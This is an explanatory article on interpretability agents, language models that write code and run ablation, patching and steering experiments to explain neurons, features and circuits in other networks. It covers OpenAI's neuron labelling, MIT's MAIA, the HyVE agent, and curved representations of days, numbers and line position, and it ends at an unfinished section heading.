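# Language-model agents that write code and run experiments to explain network components

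## What are network components, and what does an interpretability agent do?

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another neural network to explain what that network's parts do. It writes and runs code, reads the results and revises its explanation. Such agents are part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network computes its answers, whereas ordinary testing examines only the answers. Engineers specify how a network learns, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody records what each one is for. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare mechanistic interpretability to a programmer's attempt to turn a complicated binary file back into readable source code. The network under study is called the subject model, and a component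 is any part of it that can be studied on its own.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector at any depth therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the components up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can isolate one component's contribution, then delete it or swap it for another. The number or vector that a component produces on a given input is called its activation.

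An attention head moves information from one token to another. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, which determine where the head reads. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, distinguish these weights from the matrices that determine what the head copies. A simple example is the previous-token head, which always reads from the token just before the current one. If the name Dursley is split into "D", "urs" and "ley", this head records at "urs" that the previous token was "D".

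An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, usually producing a much longer list of numbers, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Researchers often think of the layer as a lookup table, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second outputs what the network has stored for it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about the location of the Space Needle. Early MLP layers retrieve the fact at the tokens of the tower's name, and attention heads later carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model outputs "Seattle".

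A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. They also require that changing the neuron's value push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts, a condition that matters for everything an agent does. Many neurons look less tidy. In one well-known image model, a neuron fired for both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic.

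Polysemantic neurons led researchers to look for better units. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, a mixture of many neurons, that stands for one concept. The token "dog" might activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features, so only a few are active at once. The dictionary typically holds 16 to 128 times as many directions as the vector has dimensions, according to Zhang and colleagues.

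A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. The smallest standard example needs only two attention heads. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model should continue with "urs". A previous-token head marks the earlier "urs" as following a "D". A later head, called an induction head, finds that mark and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. Other circuits are much larger. For example, GPT-2 small uses a circuit of 26 heads to work out which of two people receives something in a sentence.

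### The standard experiments

Some experiments only record the subject model as it runs. The most common one feeds the model a large body of text and collects the passages on which a component's activation is highest. For an attention head, researchers plot the attention pattern, the grid of weights showing how much each token reads from each earlier one. A previous-token head produces a diagonal stripe. The logit lens multiplies a vector from the middle of the network by the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end, which gives scores for possible next tokens. If "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread" score highest, the vector probably encodes something about breakfast. The method has known weaknesses. For example, Rai and colleagues note that in the earlier layers of the model BLOOM, the top token is often just the input token.

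None of these observations shows that the component matters to the output. A later layer may cancel a strong activation, for instance. Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with the computation. In ablation, they remove the component's contribution and measure what changes. They can replace its activation with zero, its average, or its activation on another input, and the choice affects the result. Rai and colleagues describe a component whose activations lie on a circle. Their average is at the centre, a value the network never produces, so any damage from replacing the activation with the average may only reflect the unusual input to later layers.

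Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a different prompt. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is", then repeat the France prompt with one head's activation copied from the Italy run. If the score of "Paris" falls relative to "Rome", that head carries information about the country. This swap tests whether the component is necessary for the answer. Copying the head's France activation into the Italy run, and measuring how much the score of "Paris" recovers, tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer.

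Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or strengthening or weakening it, and checking whether the output changes as expected. For example, steering with a direction that represents refusal can make a model refuse more or less often. Barez and colleagues caution that even when this works, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

Testing an explanation with interventions like these is called causal validation. It gives much stronger evidence than observation, but it is slow because each intervention usually needs its own run of the subject model, so someone has to choose which interventions are worth running.

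### One-line labels

Early automated methods skipped that choice. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure in their university class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. They gave GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activations, and it wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Typical labels from this line of work are "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s".

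To score a label, the team gave it to another copy of GPT-4, which saw only the label and a text and had to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The score was in essence the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a label got close to 1 if the predictions rose and fell with the neuron. The authors also proposed a causal score. It puts the predicted activations into the running subject model in place of the real ones and measures how far the output shifts, compared with the shift from using the neuron's average:

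score = 1 − (output shift with predicted activations ÷ output shift with average activation)

A perfect label scores 1, and a label that does no better than the average scores 0. This score took a lot of compute to calculate, so the team mostly relied on correlation.

The results were poor. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI wrote in its summary of the same title that most of those neurons were not very interesting. When the team searched one layer for well-explained directions instead of using its individual neurons, the average score there rose from 0.147 to 0.718, an early sign that the choice of unit mattered as much as the quality of the explainer. A high score could also mislead. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences,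 and the label "full stops" would score equally well either way. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident and found high error rates and little or no causal effect.

The use of language models to label network components spread quickly, largely because it became cheap. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at 1,300 dollars with the open model Llama 3.1, against roughly 200,000 dollars for earlier methods. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list about a dozen studies that applied this kind of labelling to neurons, features or attention heads. They also point out that when a label scores well, it is hard to know whether the label is good or the predicting model is just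 good at guessing.

The fox-and-car neuron shows how much a label can depend on which inputs someone examined. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and now works at the startup Goodfire, argued that the neuron detects pointed objects. It also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His figure for the newer Qwen3-32B is roughly 90%, counted slightly differently. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such work can guarantee a complete picture of any neuron. Even so, the new interpretation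 of the fox neuron came from trying more inputs, which a labeller working from 20 fixed passages cannot do.

### From labels to agents

A language model writes a label of the 2023 kind in a single pass, from data that it did not collect. Bills and colleagues had already found that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its label based on how the neuron responded to them. An interpretability agent works entirely by this kind of revision. It forms a hypothesis about a component, writes code for an experiment that could contradict it, runs the code on the subject model, keeps or changes the hypothesis according to the result, and then repeats the process.

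Researchers at MIT named such systems "automated interpretability agents". *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes a typical run. An agent tries the words "tree", "happiness" and "car" on an artificial neuron from FIND, a set of test functions with known answers. The neuron responds most to "car". It could be responding to cars or to vehicles in general, so the agent tries planes and boats next, and concludes that the neuron responds to road transportation. This is close, but the neuron was built to respond to ground transportation, which also includes trains. MAIA, a related agent for image models, runs the same kind of test by generating and editing pictures.

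Later designs keep this loop and differ mainly in what the agent can do within it. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), by Haklay and colleagues, runs on Claude Opus 4.1. In each round it reads the last results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments. The run ends when it gives a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues let their agent write its own Python, with helper functions for attention patterns, ablation and patching, and feed every refuted hypothesis back into the next round. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that tests both which texts activate a feature and how the feature then affects the output. This addresses the full-stop problem, where the inputs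 alone could not show what the neuron does.

An agent's answer may still be a sentence, but its work also produces artifacts, which are files that a person can run or inspect. A script commits the agent to the claim that specific steps, run on a specific subject model, give specific numbers. Another person can rerun it to check those numbers, although a script may run without error and still test the wrong thing. A program or fitted function, called an executable explanation, commits the agent to predictions. Given an input that the agent never tried, it returns the activation that the component should produce, and anyone can compare this with the real activation to see whether the explanation fails.

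A plot is weaker because it only suggests a pattern, such as a diagonal stripe in a head's attention or a gap between two groups of texts, and the reader must judge whether the pattern is real and whether it affects what the model does. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, produces many such files. One sub-agent extracts features and saves tables, statistics and visualisations, and another reads the tables and writes the explanations. A notebook combines text, code and output in one document, so a reader can follow the argument in order and rerun each step, but this format also makes a bad argument look finished.

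Even GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. An agent that returned one script, one function and one plot for each neuron would produce more than 900,000 files, far more than any research group could read. The value of this output depends on whether the explanations are right when nobody supervises the agent, and on how people can check them in bulk.

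## Why explain a component with code, an equation or a plot instead of a sentence?

A short label works well for a component that is either on or off, such as a neuron that fires on the word "blue". But many components respond by degree, and models represent some quantities as positions along a curve. A label such as "numbers" or "days of the week" identifies what the curve represents but omits its shape. A plot can show the shape, and an equation or a program can also give the numerical values.

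### A worked example

Take an invented unit whose activation on the integer a is

activation(a) = 2 + 1.5 cos(2π(a − 3)/10)

The cosine repeats every 10, so only the last digit of the number matters:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.54 | 2.46 | 3.21 | 3.50 | 3.21 | 2.46 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

A labeller given only the strongest examples, as GPT-4 was in 2023, would see 3, 13, 23 and so on, and would reasonably answer "numbers ending in 3". That label is right about a = 3 and a = 13. But it misses the activation of 3.21 at a = 4, which is 92% of the maximum, and doesn't distinguish a = 4 from a = 8, where the activation is only 0.5. If we use the label to predict one high value for numbers ending in 3 and one low value for all others, the predictions have a correlation of only 0.47 with the real activations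 over the integers from 0 to 99.

A longer sentence would do better, such as "Fires most on numbers ending in 3, and less the further the last digit is from 3, with 9 and 0 counted as neighbours." This ranks the last digits correctly but leaves out how strongly the component fires on each. Adding those amounts would make it the equation written out in words.

Feldhus and Kopf point out that a feature might represent different concepts at different activation strengths, which a label based on the strongest examples would miss. They also note that the standard scoring method loses detail because it rescales activations to between 0 and 10.

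### The circle for days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder tends to split such a concept among several features that point in similar directions. The researchers grouped similar features, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result. In both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the plot for one group showed the seven days of the week in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the twelve months in the same way.

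If α is the number of the day, its position on the circle is

circle(α) = [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)]

This arrangement makes Sunday and Monday neighbours, which would be impossible if the days lay in order along a straight line.

To test whether models use the circle, researchers gave them 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple function that reads a quantity from activations, to find the circle at the token for the day. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the token's whole activation with the one from a prompt about the other day. The two models therefore read the day from the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only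 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

### The helix for numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a formula for how models represent whole numbers. They studied three models, mainly GPT-J, on sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. When they gave GPT-J single numbers, the numbers lay roughly on a straight line along the direction in which its activations varied most. The activations also repeated as the numbers increased, most clearly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and a period of 10 tracks the last digit.

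A circle stretched along a straight line is a helix, the shape of a spring. The formula is a generalised helix, with one straight line and four circles:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the activation vector at the number's token, and C is a matrix that converts the nine values in B(a) into that vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark added the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10, but they were more cautious about it than about the shorter periods.

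To fit C, they compressed the activations to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best matched the compressed activations, and reversed the compression to get back to the model's full activation space.

A close fit would show only that the activations resemble a helix, so the researchers also tested the formula with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and patched in the vector that the formula gives for a. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer, a + b, by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The helix did better than the leading PCA components (6.13) and a polynomial (3.09). A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal relevance, so the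 formula is not flexible enough to fit anything.

The PCA summary beat the helix on three of five other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, for example, the helix scored 5.16 and PCA scored 6.65, so the activations probably contain structure that the formula leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step in which the model combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b.

Some of GPT-J's neurons look much like the invented unit above. The researchers modelled the input to each neuron's nonlinear function as a sum of linear terms and cosines of the form c · cos(2π(t − d)/T), where t is a, b or a + b, T is one of the four periods, c sets the strength and d sets where the peak falls. They fitted 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and held all the others at their averages. When the fitted values replaced the real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. This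 strongly supports the formula, but the remaining quarter depended on something the formula did not capture.

### Counting characters in a line

Curves also appear in tasks unrelated to arithmetic or the calendar. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens, so it has to compute how many characters have passed since the last line break.

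When the team averaged the model's activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions. Moving the activation to another point on the curve changed whether the model inserted a line break. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a researcher who used only the probe could easily have reported that the model stores the count along a straight line.

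The model uses the curvature to detect when a line is about to end. One attention head rotates the curve so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the head attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This rotation would be impossible if the counts lay on a straight line. The label "position in the line" would be correct, but it would not explain how the model detects that the line is about to end.

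The curve also makes it hard to label features one at a time. The Anthropic team's feature dictionary, made with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, covered the curve with ten overlapping features. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from 45 to 65. At first the researchers saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they could not tell from the top examples how the features differed. They could tell only after measuring the features on synthetic text with known line widths.

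T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B peaks about 62 characters after the last line break. Automatic labels for such features often sounded plausible but missed that they track position, so the researchers still had to plot activation against position. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved representations of age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. They showed that sparse autoencoders tend to break curves into fragments, and warned that someone who inspects one fragment alone may find no meaning in it, or a false one. An agent explaining a single feature may therefore need to examine its neighbours as well.

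### Comparing the formats

| Format | Precision | Testability | Readability | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Low; rarely includes amounts | Someone must interpret it first | High, with no training needed | Unclear boundaries and differences in strength |
| Equation | An exact number for every input | Direct comparison with real activations | Good if short, for readers who know the notation | The range where it holds, and what its variables mean |
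| Code | Exact, with room for branches and exceptions | Direct, including its intermediate steps | Falls quickly with length | Memorised cases that look like rules |
| Plot | Limited by the data and the scale | Weak; the viewer judges the pattern | High for simple shapes | Dimensions and inputs that it leaves out |

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of GPT-4's best-rated neuron labels. On average, only 64% of the inputs that fitted a label activated its neuron, and the label covered only half of the inputs that activated it. In the test sentences, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday.

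Some labels were also too vague to test properly. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts, and over 30% of labels contained the phrase "related to". Someone reading a stored label can't ask for clarification as they could in conversation. Huang and colleagues considered a restricted form of English with fixed meanings, but concluded that a programming language may be better if readers need training to understand the explanations anyway.

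Anyone can evaluate an equation on any input, including inputs where it is wrong. For example, GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, but the helix formula fitted to numbers up to 99 still returns a vector for 250, with no sign that it may not apply there. An equation with the wrong form can also fit all the available data well.

Inferring what happens between data points is just as risky. Engels and colleagues found that adding "very early" or "very late" to a weekday moved its activation in Mistral 7B towards the previous or the next day. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested that idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, by fitting a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moving the model's activation along it. In an early layer, the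 model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the circle had seven separate positions.

The time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute at most. A change of equal size in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

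This is good evidence that the weekday circle does not encode the time of day, and that the model makes little use of the points between two days. The finding may not apply to continuous quantities such as colour or temperature, because weekdays have only seven separate values. The practical problem for an agent is that circle(2.5) returns a point whether or not the model uses it.

**Code.** A program can include exceptions that would spoil an equation. If the invented unit had an activation of 0.4 for every number from 100 upwards, two extra lines would be enough:

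```
def activation(a):
    if a >= 100:
        return 0.4
    return 2 + 1.5 * cos(2 * pi * (a - 3) / 10)
```

Programs also have intermediate steps, which researchers can test separately. For example, two programs could answer the question "What month is six months after August?" in different ways. One could move six places around a circle of twelve months. The other could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both give the right answer, but a plot showing the months in a circle would suggest the first. Some researchers even run short programs in place of a model's attention heads.

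Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works like the second program. They copied part of the activation from questions about months into unrelated addition prompts. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the ordinary sum from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never gave a month. If the model had moved around a circle of months, the copied activation would not have contained the ordinary sum.

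This result is compatible with the causal test by Engels and colleagues, which showed that models read the day or month from a circle. That test changed the starting point of the calculation, so it could not show how the models get from there to the answer.

A plot can show only two or three dimensions at a time, so someone has to choose which. The circles in GPT-2 usually appear most clearly in the second and third PCA components. The first component measures how strongly the whole group of features responds, which sets the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the full shape as a cone. The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like a helix in the first three components and like a more complicated twist in the next three. An agent that saves only the clearest view may make the shape look simpler than it is.

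### What a sentence does better

Only a sentence can explain what a formula's variables stand for. The cosine formula is useless until someone adds that a is the integer in the text, and working this out can be the hardest part of the research. The Anthropic team began its study of line breaks by training probes, but made little progress because it was looking for the wrong quantities and did not yet know that the model tracks the current character count and the total line width separately. Once the researchers could describe both quantities in words, they knew which curves to look for.

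Knowing what a component is for also suggests experiments that its formula would not. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the heads that help count characters also attend to the symbol "@@", which can mark where the count should restart in listings of code changes. They inserted "@@" into ordinary prose and found that it disrupted the model's prediction of the line break.

Many concepts have no short formula. A program that detects legal clauses would need either a long list of words and exceptions or a call to another language model, and the phrase "legal clauses" is easier to understand than either. Long code can be as hard to understand as the component itself. A program that stored a neuron's activation for each of the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark used would reproduce the neuron perfectly on those sums but explain nothing. Even the helix formula is less compact than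 it looks, because for GPT-J the matrix C contains 4,096 × 9 = 36,864 fitted numbers. A person can understand only the straight line and the four periods, which fit easily into a sentence.

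## How does an agent investigate a component, step by step?

The researchers who found the weekday circle and the number helix chose every experiment themselves, but an interpretability agent has to decide on its own which inputs to try, what to measure and when to stop. MAIA, MIT's agent for image models, was one of the first to do this by writing code.

### MAIA's tools

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA starts with a task in plain English, such as describing what activates a certain neuron, and the documentation for a small Python library. In each round, GPT-4V writes a Python function that calls the library. A separate program runs the function and returns the numbers and images, which GPT-4V uses to revise its hypotheses and write the next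 function.

One part of the library runs the subject model. The agent passes in a list of images and gets back the neuron's peak activation on each one. It also gets a copy of each image in which everything is dark except the regions that activated the neuron. The rest of the library consists of six tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| dataset_exemplars | Finds the 15 images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, that activate the neuron most |
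| text2image | Generates an image from a written prompt, using Stable Diffusion |
| edit_images | Generates an image, then changes part of it according to a written instruction |
| describe_images | Has another copy of GPT-4V describe the bright regions of each image |
| summarize_images | Has another copy of GPT-4V describe what a set of images has in common |
| log_experiment | Saves results for later rounds; the agent loses anything it does not log |

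The other copy of GPT-4V has not seen the agent's hypotheses, so they cannot influence its descriptions.

MAIA usually starts with the ImageNet photos, and its instructions then require it to form several hypotheses at different levels of detail. In one run, it tested whether a neuron responded to bow ties. The hypotheses for this neuron might be bow ties, anything worn at the neck, or dressed-up pets. The agent generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. A bow-tie neuron should fire for both, but a neuron for dressed-up pets should fire only for the pet.

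The agent can run a stricter test by using the editing tool to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. If the activation stays high, something else in the picture must be causing it. Once the agent has confirmed or ruled out all its hypotheses, it writes a detailed description and a short label, such as "wheels on cars". The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), links to full logs of such runs, which often contain many more experiments than this example.

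### How MAIA's descriptions scored

Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 300 neurons, 100 from each of three image models. They compared it with MILAN, an earlier system that labels a neuron in one pass from a fixed set of images. They also recruited eight interpretability researchers, who labelled a quarter of the neurons by writing programs with MAIA's library. The researchers typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for the hardest.

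To score the descriptions, GPT-4 wrote prompts for images that should activate the neuron if a description was right, and for neutral images that should not. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each label, and the team generated those images and measured the neuron's activation on them. A higher average means that the label predicted the neuron's behaviour better:

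| Subject model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models and came close to the experts on two. In ResNet-152, nearly all of MAIA's advantage over MILAN came from the last block of layers. In the block before that, MAIA and MILAN both averaged 1.28, while the experts, using the same tools as MAIA, averaged 2.59. The experts labelled only about six neurons in that block, so this gap may be partly chance. If it is real, MAIA was choosing worse experiments than its tools allowed.

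This scoring method mainly shows which label is better, because the test images come from the labels. If every label misses one of the things that activate a neuron, the test images will probably miss it too.

The MAIA team built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector so that they would know what each one responded to. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw each neuron's true label with two descriptions and chose the description closer to the label. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to the experts' in 53%.

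Another test, which needed no judge, used MAIA's findings to improve an image classifier. The team trained the classifier on photos of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, then tested it on photos that mixed up the backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the final layer and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed whatever the background. A new classifier using only those 22 neurons was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original. A classifier using 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method from the same data reached 75.7%. This is good evidence that MAIA's experiments revealed something true about the neurons.

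Shaham and colleagues report two main kinds of failure. The image tools sometimes ignored instructions, especially for unusual edits such as replacing a person with a vase, and the bad images could lead the agent to a wrong conclusion. A better image generator, DALL-E 3, raised the average activation for ResNet-152 from 3.56 to 4.64 on the neurons the experts had also labelled. It also helped with CLIP, but not with DINO.

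The other failure was confirmation bias. In one run, the agent generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any ImageNet photo had. It then stopped experimenting and wrote a label that fitted that one image. MAIA's instructions may encourage this by having the agent update its hypotheses only when new images produce higher activations than before. An agent that follows this rule will also learn little about components whose responses are graded.

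MAIA's tools only let it choose or change the input image, so it cannot run a causal test on the neuron itself.

### HyVE's loop

Khan and colleagues built HyVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), an agent for language-model circuits. It starts with a circuit that has already been located. It receives the list of components, the number of layers and heads in the model, and a few example inputs and outputs, but it isn't told what task the model performs. It then works through the components one at a time.

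**Observation.** The agent writes a short plan that states what it wants to find out, which activations it needs and what pattern it expects. The plan must be purely descriptive, with no ablation or patching. The agent then carries it out in Python, optionally using the helper functions that Khan and colleagues supply. If the code fails, the agent sees the error message and can try again. It can run code at most five times per stage, and after that it must draw its conclusion from whatever it has.

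**Hypothesis.** The agent proposes what the component computes, which tokens or positions it works on, and what it passes to later components. If earlier hypotheses have failed, the agent must explain why and take that into account in the new hypothesis.

**Validation.** The agent plans an experiment with at least one intervention on the component and writes down the result it expects if the hypothesis is right. It has another five attempts to run the code, then must choose between "support" and "refute". Khan and colleagues tell it to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous, and to name the claim that failed.

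If a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three per component. If none of them passes, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on. Readers of the final explanations therefore need to know which ones passed a test.

Once HyVE has covered every component, it assigns each one a role from a list of five, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property of a single token. The agent doesn't see this list until the end, so the list can't narrow its hypotheses. Finally, it describes the whole circuit's task. If its component explanations conflict with the example inputs and outputs, it is instructed to trust the examples, so a correct task description is only weak evidence that the component explanations are right. With the best language model for each measure, HyVE assigned the right role to 79% of components and described 83% of tasks correctly.

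The cost was low. A run on one circuit cost an average of $1.76 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.40 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A worked example: the running fraction of "x"

One of the test models, called frac_prevs, is a two-layer transformer that reads a sequence of letters. At each position, it outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x":

output at position t = (number of "x" letters in positions 1 to t) ÷ t

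For the sequence c, x, a, the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit has two components. An MLP in the first layer detects whether each letter is "x", which we can treat as writing 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. An attention head in the second layer then averages these values over all the positions so far, which gives the fraction of letters that are "x". Khan and colleagues know that this explanation is right because the model learned to copy a short program with these two steps.

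The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, began with the MLP. It recorded the MLP's output vectors for the letters x, c, a and b, and measured the distances between them. The vector for x was about 2.65 away from the others, while the vectors for c, a and b were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. The agent therefore hypothesised that the MLP detects x and writes the same yes-or-no signal at every position.

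This observation alone could not show whether the rest of the model used the signal. Each letter's starting vector also identifies the letter, so the attention head could have read the "x" from there and ignored the MLP. To test this, the agent used activation patching. It replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and then did the reverse. In simplified form, for an "x" in position 2, the code would be:

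```
c_output = mlp_output(["c", "c", "a"], position=2)
run_with_patch(["c", "x", "a"], position=2, value=c_output)
```

The model still receives c, x, a as its input, and only the MLP's output at position 2 changes. The two possible explanations predict different results:

| Run on c, x, a | If the model relies on the MLP's signal | If the model ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/3 |
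| MLP output for "x" replaced with that for "c" | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/3 |
| MLP output for the first "c" replaced with that for "x" | 1, 1, 2/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/3 |

If the outputs had stayed at 0, 1/2 and 1/3, the agent would have had to reject its hypothesis. The hypothesis also predicts that swapping the MLP's outputs for c and a will change nothing, because both mean "not x".

The effect of the patch was about 0.97 when the agent replaced "x" with "c" and 0.99 in the other direction. On the usual scale for such tests, 0 means no change and 1 means the model behaves as if the letter itself had changed. The agent marked the hypothesis as supported, and its description of the MLP matched the correct one.

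The agent was less accurate about the attention head. It correctly described the head as combining the MLP's signals from earlier positions into a running fraction, but it also reported that the head attends mostly to the "x" positions, when the head actually gives every position equal weight.

The agent's test could not have caught this mistake. Its plan was to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the damage depended on the fraction. To see the problem, suppose that the head gave each "x" position w times as much weight as any other. With k "x" letters among the first t, its output would be

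head output = wk ÷ (wk + t − k)

If w is 1, the head's output is k/t, the correct fraction. If w is 3, the output at the end of c, x, a is 3/5 instead of 1/3. But the output still rises and falls with the true fraction, so a later step could convert it to that fraction. Replacing the head's output with its average would damage the model under either explanation.

Checking the attention weights would have settled the question. Ignoring the start-of-sequence marker, a head that averages gives each letter a weight of 1/3 at the last position of c, x, a, whereas a head with w = 3 would give them weights of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Khan and colleagues rated the agent's description and its plan as partly right. The agent had run an intervention to support its claim, but the intervention tested only whether the head mattered, not how it worked.

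### When the first hypothesis fails

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, A + B + C. One attention head in this circuit attended mainly to C at the last token. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hypothesised that it was the main head for carrying C to the end of the prompt, and predicted that accuracy would fall without it. The agent removed the head, and accuracy didn't fall.

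In the second round, the agent proposed that the head was a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing. It removed all three, and accuracy fell significantly further than when it removed only the other two. The backup explanation matched the one Khan and colleagues had reached through their own experiments. Without a second round, the agent would have had to report a wrong role or none. Removing one component at a time can be misleading because other components may be able to do the same job.

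### Fixed tools or free code?

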